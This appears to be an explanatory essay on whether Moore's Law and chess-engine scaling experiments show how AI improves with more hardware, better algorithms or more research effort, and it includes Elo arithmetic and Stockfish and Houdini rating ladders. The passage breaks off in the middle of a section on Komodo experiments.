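# Moore's Law and computer chess as evidence about the returns to hardware and algorithmic progress

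## Why were computer chips and chess programs taken as evidence about machine progress?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for most of the past half-century. People began writing chess programs around 1950. Both technologies have long numerical records of improvement, in hardware for Moore's Law and in a task that many people once took as a mark of intelligence for chess. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) later used these records, which were kept for other purposes, because there is little other data on how much performance improves with more computation, better algorithms or more research effort.

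### Good's claim and the quantity it lacked

The question matters most when machines do the research. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described that case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959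 work by Good.

Even if Good's premises are true, they establish only that each machine can design a better one. They don't establish how much better it will be or what resources designing it will take. The premises are consistent with each improvement being half the size of the one before, in which case the improvements never add up to more than twice the first and the process stalls. They are also consistent with each generation being 10% better than its predecessor, in which case the gains compound for as long as the pattern holds.

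B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That would be a very steep return on spending, but Good gave no data to support this guess.

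### Yudkowsky's list

Nearly fifty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long report on the missing quantity, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind improves when it works on making itself larger, faster or better designed. He illustrated it with a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to less than one further neutron, the reaction dies away. If the average is slightly more than one, the reaction grows slowly, and if it is well above one, the reaction explodes. Yudkowsky asked which of these regimes self-improving AI would fall into. He proposed that people on every side write down their positions as explicit curves relating investment to output, then discard the curves that contradict what has already happened.

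Yudkowsky began with the position that exponentially greater investment yields only linear gains, because most problems have exponentially many possible solutions to search through. On this view, any intelligence explosion would soon die down. He then asked whether anyone had observed anything that should change one's estimate of the probability of such an explosion. The table below summarizes the report's twelve candidates.

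| Record | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanged chess program | Exponentially more computing power | Linear gains in search depth and, it seems, in rating |
| Chess programs over time | Better algorithms | Recent progress much faster than that of chess hardware |
| Computing technology | Time | Exponential growth, with doubling times from twelve months to three years |
| Intel, the chip maker | Exponentially more researcher-hours and money | Processing power that grew by a still faster exponential |
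| Human evolution | Evolutionary time, with no sign of ever longer intervals | Large changes in mental ability |
| Humans beside chimpanzees | About four times the cortical volume | More than four times the practical return |
| Differences among living humans | Brain size | A correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ |
| World economy | Exponentially growing investment | Exponentially growing output, faster than population |
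| Science | Papers whose yearly number doubles in about 27 years | Perhaps no more change in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 |
| Books written in Europe | The printing press | A sharp, faster-than-exponential rise |
| All known technology | Human brains of nearly constant design | Ever more sophisticated technology |
| Engineers beside natural selection | Hours or days of a programmer's work | Mechanisms with hundreds of parts; a single useful mutation can need hundreds of generations to spread |

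These entries differ in quality. Yudkowsky described the comparison of evolutionary intervals as greatly oversimplified, and the entry on science rests on a judgement about how much the world changed in two forty-year periods. The larger difficulty is that the curves have different shapes, so a sceptic can claim that AI will resemble the unchanged chess program or science, while a believer can claim that it will resemble Intel or human evolution.

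Yudkowsky rejected that way of using the list. He argued that the twelve cases "are all simultaneously true", so they are not rival estimates of one universal law of returns. Each shows how output varies with some inputs while others stay fixed or change in their own way. He thought it would be more useful to find the underlying causes. For chess, that meant describing how programs improve with computing resources and the total time engineers spend on the algorithms, instead of just plotting their strength against the year. This seems right, whatever one thinks of Yudkowsky's expectation of an explosion, and chess is one of the few entries on the list where researchers can come close to describing progress this way.

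### What made chess attractive

Computer scientists took an interest in chess long before there was a record of progress to study. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, recounts the early history. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that machine chess had no practical importance but might serve as a wedge for attacking greater problems. In 1951 Turing published the first program able to play a complete game, which he had worked out on paper. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ under standard tournament conditions. Good was interested in chess programs for a more modest reason than Shannon's: they shed light on artificial intelligence and are not too difficult to write.

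Chess has other advantages for measuring progress. Results go back decades, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody has to judge how good a performance was. The rules have also stayed the same, apart from details such as when a player may claim a draw, so a program from the 1980s and one from the 2020s attempt the same task. Few other tasks in computing have all three properties.

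Good noticed early that the clear score could mislead, because a machine might sometimes beat a grandmaster with an opening trap that its programmers had stored in advance. This would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Ordinary chess results lack this safeguard, so they measure how often a program wins without separating calculation from stored knowledge.

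### How an engine works

A chess program, or engine, combines a search with an evaluation function. The search starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, then the legal replies to each, and so on, forming a tree of possible continuations. A ply is one move by one side, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies. Search depth is the number of plies the engine looks ahead, and each position it examines is a node. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game unless play is nearly over, so the engine stops at some depth and applies its evaluation function, which converts a position into a number without searching further. A crude function counts material, giving one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Better functions also consider factors such as king safety, and the leading engines now use a neural network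 to evaluate positions.

The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming each side will choose its best move. Suppose White has two possible moves. After move A, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White. After move B, they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black would answer A with the reply worth −1 and B with the reply worth 0, so B is the better move, even though A could lead to the +3 position. If the engine has already calculated that B is worth 0, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, however many other replies Black has. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without changing the value of the best move.

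A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so a search to four plies without pruning ends in about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions, and a fifth ply multiplies that by 35 again. Pruning can at best reduce the multiplier to about its square root, roughly six, so the work still grows exponentially with depth. If each further ply multiplies the work by *b*, an engine that can examine *N* nodes reaches a depth of about log *N* / log *b*. This is why the first entry in the table shows depth growing linearly as computation grows exponentially.

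The number of nodes an engine can examine per move depends on the machine's speed and the time control, which limits how long the players can think. Speed is usually measured in nodes per second, but this figure also depends on the program. Faster chips and more efficient code raise it. A more elaborate evaluation function lowers it but often improves play. Programmers can therefore make an engine stronger on the same machine by pruning more of the tree, searching promising lines more deeply, evaluating positions better, or processing each node faster.

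### The Elo scale

The usual scale of playing strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one, a draw as a half and a loss as zero. For a difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 gives an expected score of 64%. For 379 points, 10^(−0.9475) is 0.113, and 1/1.113 gives about 90%. The world chess federation works from printed tables, to which FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes this formula as a close approximation.

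FIDE (2023) calls its rating scale arbitrary and notes that a perfect score leaves the rating difference indeterminate, though its tables list the difference as 800 points by convention. If a program wins every game, testers can tell that it is stronger than its opponents but not by how much. To place it on the scale, they need opponents that sometimes win or draw against it.

Under the Elo formula, whether a chess engine's progress looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is exactly 10^(D/400), where D is the difference in their ratings, so every 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten and every 120 points roughly doubles it. Suppose an engine gains 120 points each time its computation doubles. Its rating grows linearly while its computation grows exponentially, which looks like sharply diminishing returns.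 But the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's also roughly doubles each time, so by that measure the returns don't diminish.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's announcement, *New report*, raised this problem in a general form, objecting that the report did not explain why intelligence should have a numerical scale or what a linear or exponential increase in it would be. That objection is hard to answer for intelligence in general, but chess at least has the Elo scale, which has a definite meaning in terms of expected results. Still, a straight line in Elo points depends on the choice of that scale, and does not by itself show that the returns to computation are poor in any wider sense.

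### Three returns that are easy to confuse

The return to hardware is the strength an unchanged program gains from a faster machine or a longer time control. An experimenter can measure it by giving one engine more and more computation and plotting its rating at each step, which produces a fixed-software curve. The return to software is the strength gained from a better program when the machine and the time control stay the same. The natural test is to run an old engine and a new one on identical computers. The return to research effort is the improvement in hardware or software from another year of a researcher's work or another dollar of research spending. Measuring it requires data on both effort and progress. Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the effort.

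A graph of the best rating in each year combines all of these. Suppose ten programmers raise an engine's rating by 50 points in a year, and a decade later forty programmers, on similar machines, also raise it by 50. The graph is a straight line, but research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

Yudkowsky wrote that in most fields of computing that are visibly improving, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer do better than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He thought this was definitely true of chess, even though the efforts of chess programmers were small compared with what Intel spent on chips. The comparison of algorithms with computers concerns the returns to software and hardware over a decade, while the remark about Intel concerns the returns to research effort and would need separate evidence.

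Yudkowsky's list compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, with the engine Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Software may well account for most of the 500-point difference, but this comparison cannot show that, because the program and the machine both changed and the ratings come from different pools of opponents. Deep Rybka's rating rests on 1,251 games for the Swedish Chess Computer Association, on whose list Deep Blue never played. The hardware figure for Deep Rybka also appears to be a mistake. AI Impacts lists the processor it ran on, Intel's Q6600, at 2.4 gigahertz, which is a clock rate. The chip has four cores, each capable of several floating-point operations per clock cycle, so its peak capacity was higher than the figure quoted for Deep Blue, not about a fifth of it, as the list implies.

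Computing power is an input to progress in chess, but it is the output of chip research. Moore's Law describes only how fast that output grows, so estimating the return to research also requires knowing how much work went into each doubling. Computers already do part of that work. Yudkowsky noted that the largest processors of 2013 had more than two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design them without computers.

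## What does Moore's Law measure, and does it still hold?

People use "Moore's Law" to refer to at least four curves: the number of transistors on a chip, how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions, the total operations a machine performs per second, and the operations per second that a dollar buys. Gordon Moore's forecasts were about the first. For about thirty years, chips with more transistors also ran faster and made computing cheaper, so it was easy to treat the four as one. They have since diverged. Transistor counts still rise, but on a single piece of silicon they now take more than two years to double.

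### Moore's two forecasts

Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a short magazine article largely about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the cost of defective chips outweighs the saving. So at any given time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

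Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Doubling every year since 1959 had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as using less of the surface for isolation and wiring. He thought this source could yield at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since the 640-fold growth from larger chips and finer lines alone is a doubling every 1.7 years over the sixteen years.

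Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of transistor counts every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi tried to trace the origin of the popular eighteen-month version. Moore denied having given that figure and recalled that an Intel colleague had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. If so, the colleague had turned a claim about transistor counts into one about performance. Others then applied the eighteen-month figure to whole computers and later to the price of computing, the curve that the futurist Ray Kurzweil went on to extrapolate.

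### Why speed stalled while density rose

Smaller transistors used to be faster as well, and Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed why. Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, divides the voltages by κ, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The consequences follow in order:

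- The current through the transistor falls by κ.
- Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by κ, because its area shrinks by κ² while its insulating layer becomes κ times thinner.
- The switching delay is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by κ.
- The power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- The area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

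With κ at 1.4, a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules on transistors scaled down by a factor of five. The small transistors' electrical behaviour closely matched that of the large ones once voltage and current were rescaled by the same factor.

They also found an exception. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. The steepness of that exponential depends on temperature and does not change when the transistor shrinks. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explained how this exception ended the scaling. Its figures imply that lowering the threshold by 80 millivolts multiplies leakage by about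 ten. Leakage eventually became a significant part of a chip's power, and engineers could no longer lower the threshold without using too much power. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for transistors to switch quickly, so from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards it almost stopped falling too.

The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under Dennard's rules, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ cut this energy by a factor of κ³, which offset the heat from fitting κ² times as many transistors in the same area and switching them κ times as often. With the voltage fixed, the energy falls only by a factor of κ. Shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 therefore produces 40% more heat per unit of area at the same clock speed, or twice the original heat if the clock speed also rises by a factor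 of 1.4, as it did under Dennard's rules.

Designers had been doubling clock frequency with each generation, faster than transistors improved, and power density had already risen about thirtyfold. That left little room for it to rise further, so clock speeds levelled off around 2004. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of that year ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips of 2025 reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. Processors now do more work in each clock cycle, so serial speed has grown somewhat more than clock speed, but much more slowly than in the 1990s.

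The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without Dennard scaling, a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually melt. Density still kept rising after the scaling broke down, because designers stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors for other purposes, notably more processor cores. Horowitz and colleagues note that two units running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, if the task can be divided between them.

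The assumed growth rate strongly affects estimates of how much hardware has contributed to progress in chess. Over eight years, doubling every eighteen months gives an increase of 2^(8/1.5), or about 40-fold, and Moore's two-year rule gives 16-fold. But on one chess benchmark, a good consumer processor from 2021 was only about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The newer chip had sixteen cores and the older one four, so each core was only about twice as fast. A forecaster who assumed the 40-fold figure would count 5.3 doublings of computation instead of three. If every doubling added the same number of Elo points, that forecaster would credit hardware with nearly twice the gain it had produced.

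### Tuomi's challenge

Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's Law as "the only stable ruler" companies could rely on. Tuomi argued that the law "never was valid". He fitted trends to Intel's own list of processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The counts then jumped because Intel began putting more memory on the processor chip. In 1998, for example, one version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and the next, a couple of months later, had 19 million because of the added memory.

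Tuomi also showed how much freedom people have in drawing the graph. A 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if dated by when it became available, but perhaps in 1983 if dated by the volume shipped. At a two-year doubling time, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of eleven. Moore's 1975 data point has a similar weakness. It was a 16,384-bit memory chip that Moore's calculation treated as having about 64,000 components, and Intel soon stopped making it.

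These criticisms show that transistor counts did not double at a steady pace, and that the two-year rule is a poor guide to many shorter periods. They do less to undermine the rule as a long-run average. Tuomi's endpoints are 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, which works out to 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months, almost exactly Moore's revised rate. Mark Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that the pace of manufacturing changed too, with new generations of chip technology arriving about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years after that.

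Tuomi was less successful against the claim that the price of computing halves every eighteen months, because he made an arithmetical mistake. He cited estimates that desktop computer prices, adjusted for improvements in the machines, fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted these to halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months. But a price that falls by 41% a year is down to 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. The correct figures for the three periods are about 42, 20 and 16 months, so on these estimates prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the popular version of the law implies. Tuomi's broader point still holds, since no single exponential fits all three periods. He also cited a rival estimate of only 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, so economists using different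 methods disagreed about how fast prices were falling.

### The curves in 2025 and 2026

Three companies now make the densest chips: TSMC of Taiwan, Intel and Samsung. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026), which draws on chips the firm took apart, reported in July that TSMC's newest process, N2, was in high-volume production and Intel's 18A had entered manufacturing. Samsung's SF2 looked more like an evolution of its predecessor than a large step, and 50% to 60% of the chips made with it worked.

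Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports TechInsights' estimates of transistor density: 313 million per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. These estimates are for the most tightly packed logic and are based on the companies' technical disclosures, not on counts from finished chips. Such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of circuits, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. TrendForce relays a figure of only 184 million for 18A. If density doubles every two years, the gap between the two estimates for 18A equals about nine months of progress.

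Moore wrote in his 1965 article that existing manufacturing tolerances allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, or about 390 per square millimetre. In a rough comparison, the N2 figure is some 800,000 times higher, equivalent to one doubling every three years over six decades. Transistors per chip grew faster than density because chips also became larger.

The number of transistors in a processor is still rising, partly because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia reports 15.3 billion transistors for its P100 processor of 2016 and 208 billion for its GB300 of 2025, which is made of two pieces of silicon. The count doubled every 2.4 years per package, but every 3.3 years per piece of silicon.

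Performance grew much more over the same nine years. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance at 5.5 times its inflation-adjusted price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Most of the performance gain must come from changes other than the fourteenfold rise in transistors, such as adding circuits specialised for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers only 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the speed newer chips gain from using less precise numbers.

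Across all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses estimated prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, but the calculation prices Google's and Amazon's chips near what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

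The table sets these rates beside two from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which describe the industry as a whole.

| Curve | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the most tightly packed components | 1965–2025 | About 800,000-fold | 3.1 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 7-fold | 3.3 years |
| Transistors per package, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 14-fold | 2.4 years |
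| Clock speed of the fastest desktop chips | 2004–2025 | 1.6-fold | Less than one doubling |
| Chess benchmark on good consumer processors | 2013–2021 | 8-fold | 2.7 years |
| Peak performance, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | About 200-fold | 1.2 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
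| Computation used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 5 months |

Anyone who extrapolates "hardware progress" as a single number is choosing one of these rows, and the choice can matter more than any uncertainty within a row. Over five years, the last three rates compound to about 7-fold, 98-fold and 3,100-fold. The first describes what a fixed budget buys. The second also reflects the industry's growing spending on chips, and the third reflects developers' decisions to use more chips at once and train for longer. Calling all of the 3,100-fold growth hardware progress would therefore count increased spending as an improvement in technology. For a chess engine on a home computer, the relevant measure is how many nodes per second it can search on a processor its users would buy, not industry spending or the performance of specialised AI chips. On the 2013–2021 benchmark,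 this speed grew more slowly than even a doubling every two years.

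## How much stronger does a faster computer make a chess program?

Doubling a chess engine's computation has usually added about 40 to 150 Elo points, depending on the engine, how much computation it already had and how the testers set up the games. The gain generally shrinks as the computation grows. How fast it shrinks is less certain, partly because many experiments included too few games to measure it.

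### From nodes to rating points

Search depth is about log *N* / log *b*, where *N* is the number of nodes and *b* the factor by which each further ply multiplies the work. Suppose that every extra ply adds the same number of Elo points, *e*. Then

rating = constant + *e* × log *N* / log *b*,

and doubling *N* adds *e* × log 2 / log *b* points, however large *N* already is. The relation between nodes and depth is arithmetic. The constant value of a ply is an assumption about chess, and only experiments can check it.

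Alpha-beta pruning lowers *b*, at best from about 35 to about 6. The logarithm of 35 is about twice that of 6, so a program can search about twice as deep with the same number of nodes, and each doubling of computation adds about twice as many points. If a ply adds 200 points, a doubling adds 39 without pruning and 77 with it. The form of the equation doesn't change, so strength still rises linearly with the logarithm of computation.

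### Belle and the early experiments

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories was the first to test the value of a ply by playing versions of a chess machine against each other that differed only in search depth. He used Belle, a special-purpose machine that he had built with Joe Condon and that examined 160,000 positions per second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

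*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports Ken Thompson's findings from his chess program Belle, citing a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. Each extra ply of search added about 200 Elo points between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000, which Belle reached at about seven plies. Levy and Newborn estimated that an engine needs six times the speed to search one ply deeper. Doubling the speed therefore adds log 2 / log 6, or 0.387, of a ply, which is worth about 77 points in the 1,400 to 2,000 range.

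Levy and Newborn also found that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained 200 Elo points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for gains from better software over those years. Most of the period also came after the best programs had passed 2,000 Elo, above which Belle's results predict smaller gains. Both objections seem right, so the historical finding is weak support for the 200-point figure.

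Deep Blue's engineers used a slightly lower estimate in their planning, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 points per doubling (quoted in Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*).

The early measurements were less precise than these round numbers suggest. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists seven self-play experiments published between 1982 and 1997. The two with Belle found average gains of 246 and 217 points per ply, and those with Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk found 195 to 232. The other two varied speed or time instead of depth, and found 156 points per doubling for TechMate and 109 for Zugzwang. Most of the matches were very short, and Belle's had only 20 games each.

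Heinz takes the standard error of a player's score to be √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*), where *w* is the fraction of points scored in *n* games. A score of 15½ out of 20 corresponds to a gap of about 215 rating points, but the formula gives a 95% range of 59% to 96% for the true score, or about 65 to 540 rating points. Such a match can show that the deeper search is stronger, but not whether the eighth ply is worth less than the fifth. Heinz concluded that none of the seven experiments could settle that question and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

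Heinz then played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, with 1,050 to 3,000 games in each match. Going from five plies to six added 159 points, and from six to seven added 169. Each later ply added less than the one before, down to 84 points for the twelfth. Heinz found with 95% confidence that some of the later plies were worth less than the early ones, but he could not measure the decline precisely. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had thought.

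### The Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 ladders

A tester can also measure how an engine's strength changes with computation, keeping the software fixed, by repeatedly halving the computation and playing each version against the next. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, did this for Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source engine. It started from a published rating of 3,302 on an older processor playing 40 moves in 15 minutes, which allowed about 22.5 seconds and 17.5 million nodes per move. After twelve halvings, at about 4,300 nodes per move, the calculated rating was 1,903.

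hippke added results from someone else's similar experiment with Houdini 3, a commercial engine. The two ladders cover nearly the same numbers of nodes, so the gains can stand side by side.

| Nodes per move after doubling | Stockfish 8: points gained | Houdini 3: points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 14 | – |
| 8.7 million | 20 | – |
| About 4.2 million | 28 | 79 |
| About 2.1 million | 35 | 93 |
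| About 1.1 million | 108 | 115 |
| About 530,000 | 67 | 134 |
| About 260,000 | 53 | 136 |
| About 130,000 | 175 | 156 |
| About 66,000 | 86 | 179 |
| About 33,000 | 277 | 208 |
| About 17,000 | 201 | 237 |
| About 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| About 4,000 | – | 303 |

Neither column is constant, so the simple equation does not hold over this range. Houdini's gain from each doubling falls to about a quarter of its initial size after ten more doublings. Stockfish's falls much further, and at two to four million nodes per move it is only about a third of Houdini's.

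The Stockfish column is also much less precise. The first match, which gave the 14-point gain, had only 100 games. For evenly matched players, Heinz's formula gives a 95% margin of about 68 points either way. Draws make the total score vary less, so the margin is narrower if many games are drawn, but even with 70% draws it is about 37 points. This match alone therefore can't show that the extra time helped. The first four steps together give a more precise estimate. If each had 100 games and 70% draws, the average gain per doubling would be between about 5 and 43 points, which is clearly below the gains lower down the ladder.

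The roughness can't all come from playing too few games. hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the second half of the ladder, and the gains there still go from 175 to 86 to 277. One possible cause is the very short thinking time. On the machine described in the post, 4,300 nodes take about half a millisecond, so small delays in starting or stopping a search could noticeably change how much computation each side got. The node counts in the ladder come from repeated halving, so they would not reflect such delays.

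The smallest Stockfish gains are probably too low as a general guide. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a 1,000-game match in which one version of the engine had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move and the other had eight times as long. The extra time was worth 218 points, give or take 16, or 73 per doubling. The sample command in hippke's post also doesn't specify a set of opening positions. If the games all began from the standard starting position, they may have produced more draws and smaller gaps than a test with varied openings.

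### Do the gains hold against other opponents?

Each rating on hippke's ladder depends on every match above it. Engines tend to show larger rating gaps against copies of themselves than against other opponents, and this bias accumulates over a chain of matches. If each step overstated the gap by a fifth, the version at 4,300 nodes should be rated about 2,140 instead of 1,903.

In a forum discussion, *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the commercial engine Komodo, described a way to check for this bias. Komodo's 64-bit version was identical to its 32-bit version but ran almost exactly twice as fast, and a public rating list had tested both. Over seven releases, the faster version led by an average of 71 points at 40 moves in 40 minutes, with every gap between 62 and 82. In games ten times faster, it led by about 90. Another forum member, Kai Laskos, had fitted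 a formula to matches of 2,000 to 4,000 games, which gave 62 points for the slower games and 98 for the faster ones. So the bias can't have been large for this engine.

A less direct check gives a lower figure. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Grace attributes about 30 of these points to the 64-bit system and 30 to 60 to each doubling of cores, which leaves 0 to 30 for the faster processor. This remainder is very uncertain because it comes from subtracting several rough estimates. The total is easier to interpret, since it implies that three doublings of nominal capacity added an average of at most 40 points each.

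Extra cores strengthen a chess program less than extra speed does. In the Stockfish project's tests, running the engine on eight processor threads instead of one added 179 rating points, while giving it eight times as much thinking time added 218. Most of the recent growth in consumer processors' capacity for chess has come from extra cores, so estimates based on longer thinking times tend to overstate the gain from newer hardware.

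### Why the gains fade

Modern engines search much deeper than Belle did by skipping most of the tree. The Stockfish project calculates an average multiplier per ply by taking the *d*-th root of the nodes needed to reach depth *d*. At depth 49 from the starting position, the multiplier is about 1.68 for Stockfish 10 and 1.49 for Stockfish 17, compared with Levy and Newborn's figure of six. The stated depth is now nominal, since the engine examines only a few lines that far. But a smaller multiplier, *b* in the basic equation, means that each doubling of speed adds more plies, which partly offsets the shrinking gain in strength from each ply. Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, gave this as the reason that doubling the speed still added as much strength as it had twenty years earlier.

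Schröder's own measurements in *Experiments*, where versions of Stockfish 9 played each other at fixed depths, allow a rough test of this explanation. Between depths 16 and 25, each ply added 46 points on average. According to the Stockfish project's node counts, each ply over the same range multiplied the work by about 1.45, so doubling the work should add 1.85 plies, or about 85 points. When Schröder doubled the engine's time from one minute to two for 40 moves, it gained 83 points. The match is this close partly by luck, since the gains from single plies ranged from 21 to 84 points.

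Draws also shrink the gap between deeper and shallower searches. In Heinz's experiment, the deeper version of Fritz lost about 11% of its games at most depths. As search depth increased, its wins fell from 56% to 36% and its draws rose from 31% to 52%, because the shallower version defended well enough to draw more often.

The programmer H. G. Muller explained that Elo can be misleading when nearly all games end in draws, because players who differ greatly in how often they make losing mistakes can have almost the same rating lead. Suppose one player wins 9.9% of games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest, while another wins 10.9% and loses 1.1%. Both score about 55%, which puts them about 35 points ahead of their opponents, but the second loses eleven times as often.

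Draws become more common partly because strong engines are getting closer to perfect play. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. This effect can be extreme, as in draughts, where two leading programs, Cake and Kingsrow, drew 620 of their 624 games in a match from about 2004. A much faster computer could hardly have changed the score.

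Finally, programmers tune engines for particular speeds. According to hippke, developers test most changes to Stockfish in very fast games, because they need thousands of games to detect a small improvement, but the main competitions give them a reason to make it play well at longer times too. Probably nobody tunes it for a few thousand nodes per move. The lower part of the ladder may therefore be steep partly because the program is running far outside the conditions it was designed for.

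### Which curve fits best?

Don Dailey, another of Komodo's programmers, described an experiment he ran that avoids the problem of chained matches in the forum thread *Elo Increase per Doubling*. Eleven versions of Komodo, searching from 512 to about 524,000 nodes per move, all played each other. Each version played about 2,740 games, and the margins of error were 20 to 37 points. Dailey set the weakest version's rating at 1,500, and the strongest version, which searched ten doublings more nodes, was rated 3,128.

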